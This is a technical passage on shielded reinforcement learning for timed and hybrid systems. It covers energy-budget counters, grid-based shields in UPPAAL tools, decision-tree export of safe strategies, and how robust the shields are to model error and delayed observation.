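The controllers never crashed with a shield. The shield's effect on reward depended on how bad the controller was. Without the shield, the four-car controller crashed in about 1% of runs. Adding the shield reduced its reward by a third, because the shield also guards against braking patterns that the simulated leader almost never produces. The ten-car controller crashed in nearly every run without the shield, and adding it more than tripled the reward.

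Training under the shield made the final controller worse in all five cases. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite. In its cruise-control task, a controller trained under a shield had a cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for one that received its shield only after training. That shield let the learner choose only from safe actions, whereas the platoon shield corrected actions the learner had already chosen. This may explain the disagreement, but the tasks and learning algorithms also differed.

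Shielding during training is harder to avoid on a real robot, because an unshielded learner can damage the machine or need a person to rescue it. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) therefore enforces time windows for a robot's tasks throughout training.

### Turning the energy budget into a counter

The shield computed so far would let the robot leave at minute 0 and use 21 units. The shield cannot enforce a budget, because guards never test accumulated cost. A whole-number counter with an upper limit avoids this restriction. It has finitely many values, so the engineer can make its value part of the location, and the game remains an ordinary timed game.

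Suppose the robot acts only at multiples of a tenth of a minute, and the counter measures tenths of a unit. Each tick adds 5 in the dock, 10 on the ramp and 1 in the level aisle, and entering the hatch adds 10 from the ramp or 70 from the aisle. For a budget of 15 units, the counter runs from 0 to 150, and any move that would take it higher leads to the error location. If the robot leaves after k ticks, its total is

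210 − 5k by the ramp and 90 + 4k by the level aisle.

Both totals are at most 150 when k is between 12 and 15, so the new shield permits departures from minute 1.2 to minute 1.5. The controller can now learn to minimise the average cost without exceeding the budget. If each route comes up half the time, the best permitted departure is at minute 1.5. Its average cost is 14.25 units, compared with 14 without the counter, but the worst-case cost falls from 17 units to 15.

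If the environment can act between ticks, the counter has to count each tick in full as soon as it begins. The counter is then never below the true consumption, so a controller that keeps the counter within the budget also keeps the true consumption within it.

This construction is consistent with the two-clock theorem because it decides only whether a controller that acts on ticks can keep a rounded-up total within the budget. If one can, that also answers question 2, whether any controller could stay within the budget, but if none can, question 2 remains open because a finer tick may help. For example, with a budget of 14.4 units, the robot would have to leave between 13.2 and 13.5 ticks. No whole number of ticks falls in that range, so the shield permits no departure, although leaving at minute 4/3 in real time meets the budget.

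The counter enlarges the game, potentially multiplying its number of locations by 151. With a one-second tick and energy measured in sixtieths of a unit, this factor rises to 901. A budget of 200 units for a whole shift, measured in tenths, requires 2,001 values, and a second budget multiplies the number again. For a single delivery, the counter is unnecessary because the energy used in the dock is always five times x, so the shield can test x instead. Over a shift, many different histories can lead to the same clock readings, and the shield uses the counter to distinguish them.

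### Plants with speeds and distances

Clocks cannot describe a car's speed or its distance from an obstacle. For systems with such quantities, Brorholt and colleagues divide the state space into a grid of cells and play the safety game on the cells. The algorithm starts with all cells that contain only safe states. It removes a cell if every action there could lead to a cell outside the set, and repeats this until it can remove no more.

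The hard step is finding which cells an action can lead to. This is undecidable in general for nonlinear plants, so the method simulates the plant from evenly spaced points in each cell. The test case is a ball that a player must keep bouncing. A shield computed with two points per dimension on a coarser grid failed in a test. With four points per dimension on a grid of 3.6 million cells, the computation took 19 minutes, and the shield did not fail in a million runs with random actions. An alternative method that computes a guaranteed enclosure of the reachable states took 41 hours on the same grid.

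*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) builds the sampling method into UPPAAL. In its version of the ball game, every hit adds a penalty of 1, and a learner without a shield stopped hitting, so the ball came to rest in all 10,000 test runs. With the shield, the learner used about 35 hits in two minutes, and none of 10,000 runs failed. With 99% confidence, the probability of failure is at most 0.00053. That still allows about five failures a day in a fleet making 10,000 such runs daily, whereas a shield computed exactly from a timed game allows none as long as the model is right.

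The tool lets the engineer leave variables out of the grid, and this example leaves out the number of hits. This keeps the shield at 1.43 million cells, which took 218 seconds to compute, but the shield therefore cannot limit the hits. A counter from 0 to 40 would multiply the number of cells by 41. If the time per cell stayed the same, the computation would take about two and a half hours.

A better choice of variables can save far more grid cells and computation time than a counter adds. When the grid uses the ball's mechanical energy instead of its height, 1,300 cells are enough, and the computation takes 5 seconds.

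### Exporting the strategy as a decision tree

A strategy computed this way can be too large for the robot's processor. For a cruise-control task, Stratego produced a list of 5,931,154 entries. Ashok and colleagues turned it into a decision tree with 2,713 nodes that each test one variable against a constant or give an action. An embedded program can run such a tree as nested if-statements.

Standard tree-learning software would break the guarantee because it gives each leaf the answer that is right for most of the situations there. If braking were necessary in two situations out of ten, the leaf might still permit acceleration. Ashok and colleagues keep only the actions that are safe in every situation in the leaf. They use the same rule to shrink the safe strategy before learning begins. If one leaf permits only braking and its neighbour permits braking or coasting, the merged leaf permits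 only braking.

Permitting fewer actions raises the cost, which is the accumulated distance to the car in front. Two rounds of merging cut the final tree to 1,267 nodes but raised the cost from 2,627 to 4,240. A further restriction on splitting gave a tree of 1,131 nodes with a cost of 14,039. All of these trees are safe.

A tree is easier to read than a neural network, but that alone does not make its long-run behaviour decidable. Schilling and Zimmermann report that they have also encoded two-counter machines in closed loops with decision-tree controllers, whose tests have the form x ≤ c. A tree can test which line of the machine's program comes next and whether a counter is at most 0, and then select the command "add 1" or "subtract 1". If the plant carries out the command on a variable with no upper limit, the loop runs the program.

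The robot's tree avoids this problem because its rule, "wait if x is below 1.5, otherwise leave", tests only a clock. The tree is therefore a timed automaton after a change of units, as is any tree whose inputs are locations, clocks and bounded counters and whose outputs are "wait" or a transition. An algorithm can then compute the exported controller's exact worst-case energy use, here 15 units, although the learning only estimated an average.

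Stratego learns strategies that are trees from the start, so exporting them loses nothing. A tree fitted to an ordinary ReLU network usually just approximates it, so the manufacturer has to install the tree instead of the network to benefit from the calculation.

### When the model or the shield is wrong

A shield's guarantee depends on its model of the plant, which must include everything the plant can do. The model may also include behaviour that never occurs, but this makes the shield stricter than necessary. In the robot's game, traffic determines what happens at the junction without delay. If traffic can hold the robot there for up to 0.2 minutes, a robot that leaves the dock at minute 2 can arrive too late, even though the shield permits that departure. The corrected shield must make the robot leave by minute 1.8.

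Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, built a deliberately pessimistic model for a driving simulator, with stronger acceleration and weaker brakes than the simulated car. The shielded car never violated its safety requirement, but rounding positions and speeds to a grid occasionally took it into states where the shield permitted no action, so the induction no longer applied. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes uncertainty about the plant in the definition, which requires the controller to comply with the shield under every behaviour that an uncertain model allows.

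Late information shrinks the set of safe actions further. If the shield receives a pedestrian's position late, it must allow for everywhere the pedestrian may have moved since. Cano Córdoba and colleagues compute shields for a known maximum delay. For a pedestrian crossing, the computation took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of 1.5 seconds, and longer delays made the car brake earlier. Their games advance in fixed steps, but *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) names delay-resilient shields for timed automata as possible future work. Larsen and Zimmermann's translation for games with a bounded number of pending actions seems to offer a way to build them.

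The shield's reaction time matters most for a post-shield, which intervenes at the last possible moment. If the robot's shield needs a second to react at x = 2, the robot misses the hatch. The engineer has to include this second in the game, which makes the latest possible departure earlier.

A dangerous moment can also fall between two control ticks. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a component that can insert commands at any time. In its example, a faulty cruise control issues one command a second and would eventually bring the car within 10 metres of the one in front. The rules permit acceleration only while the gap is at least 100 metres. When the gap falls below this limit after 5.22 seconds, the component inserts a command to hold the speed before the next tick. It later blocks an attempt to accelerate when the gap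 is 79 metres, and inserts a command to slow down at 10.67 seconds. To find these moments, it analyses the car's possible motion while the car is driving, so the analysis has a deadline.
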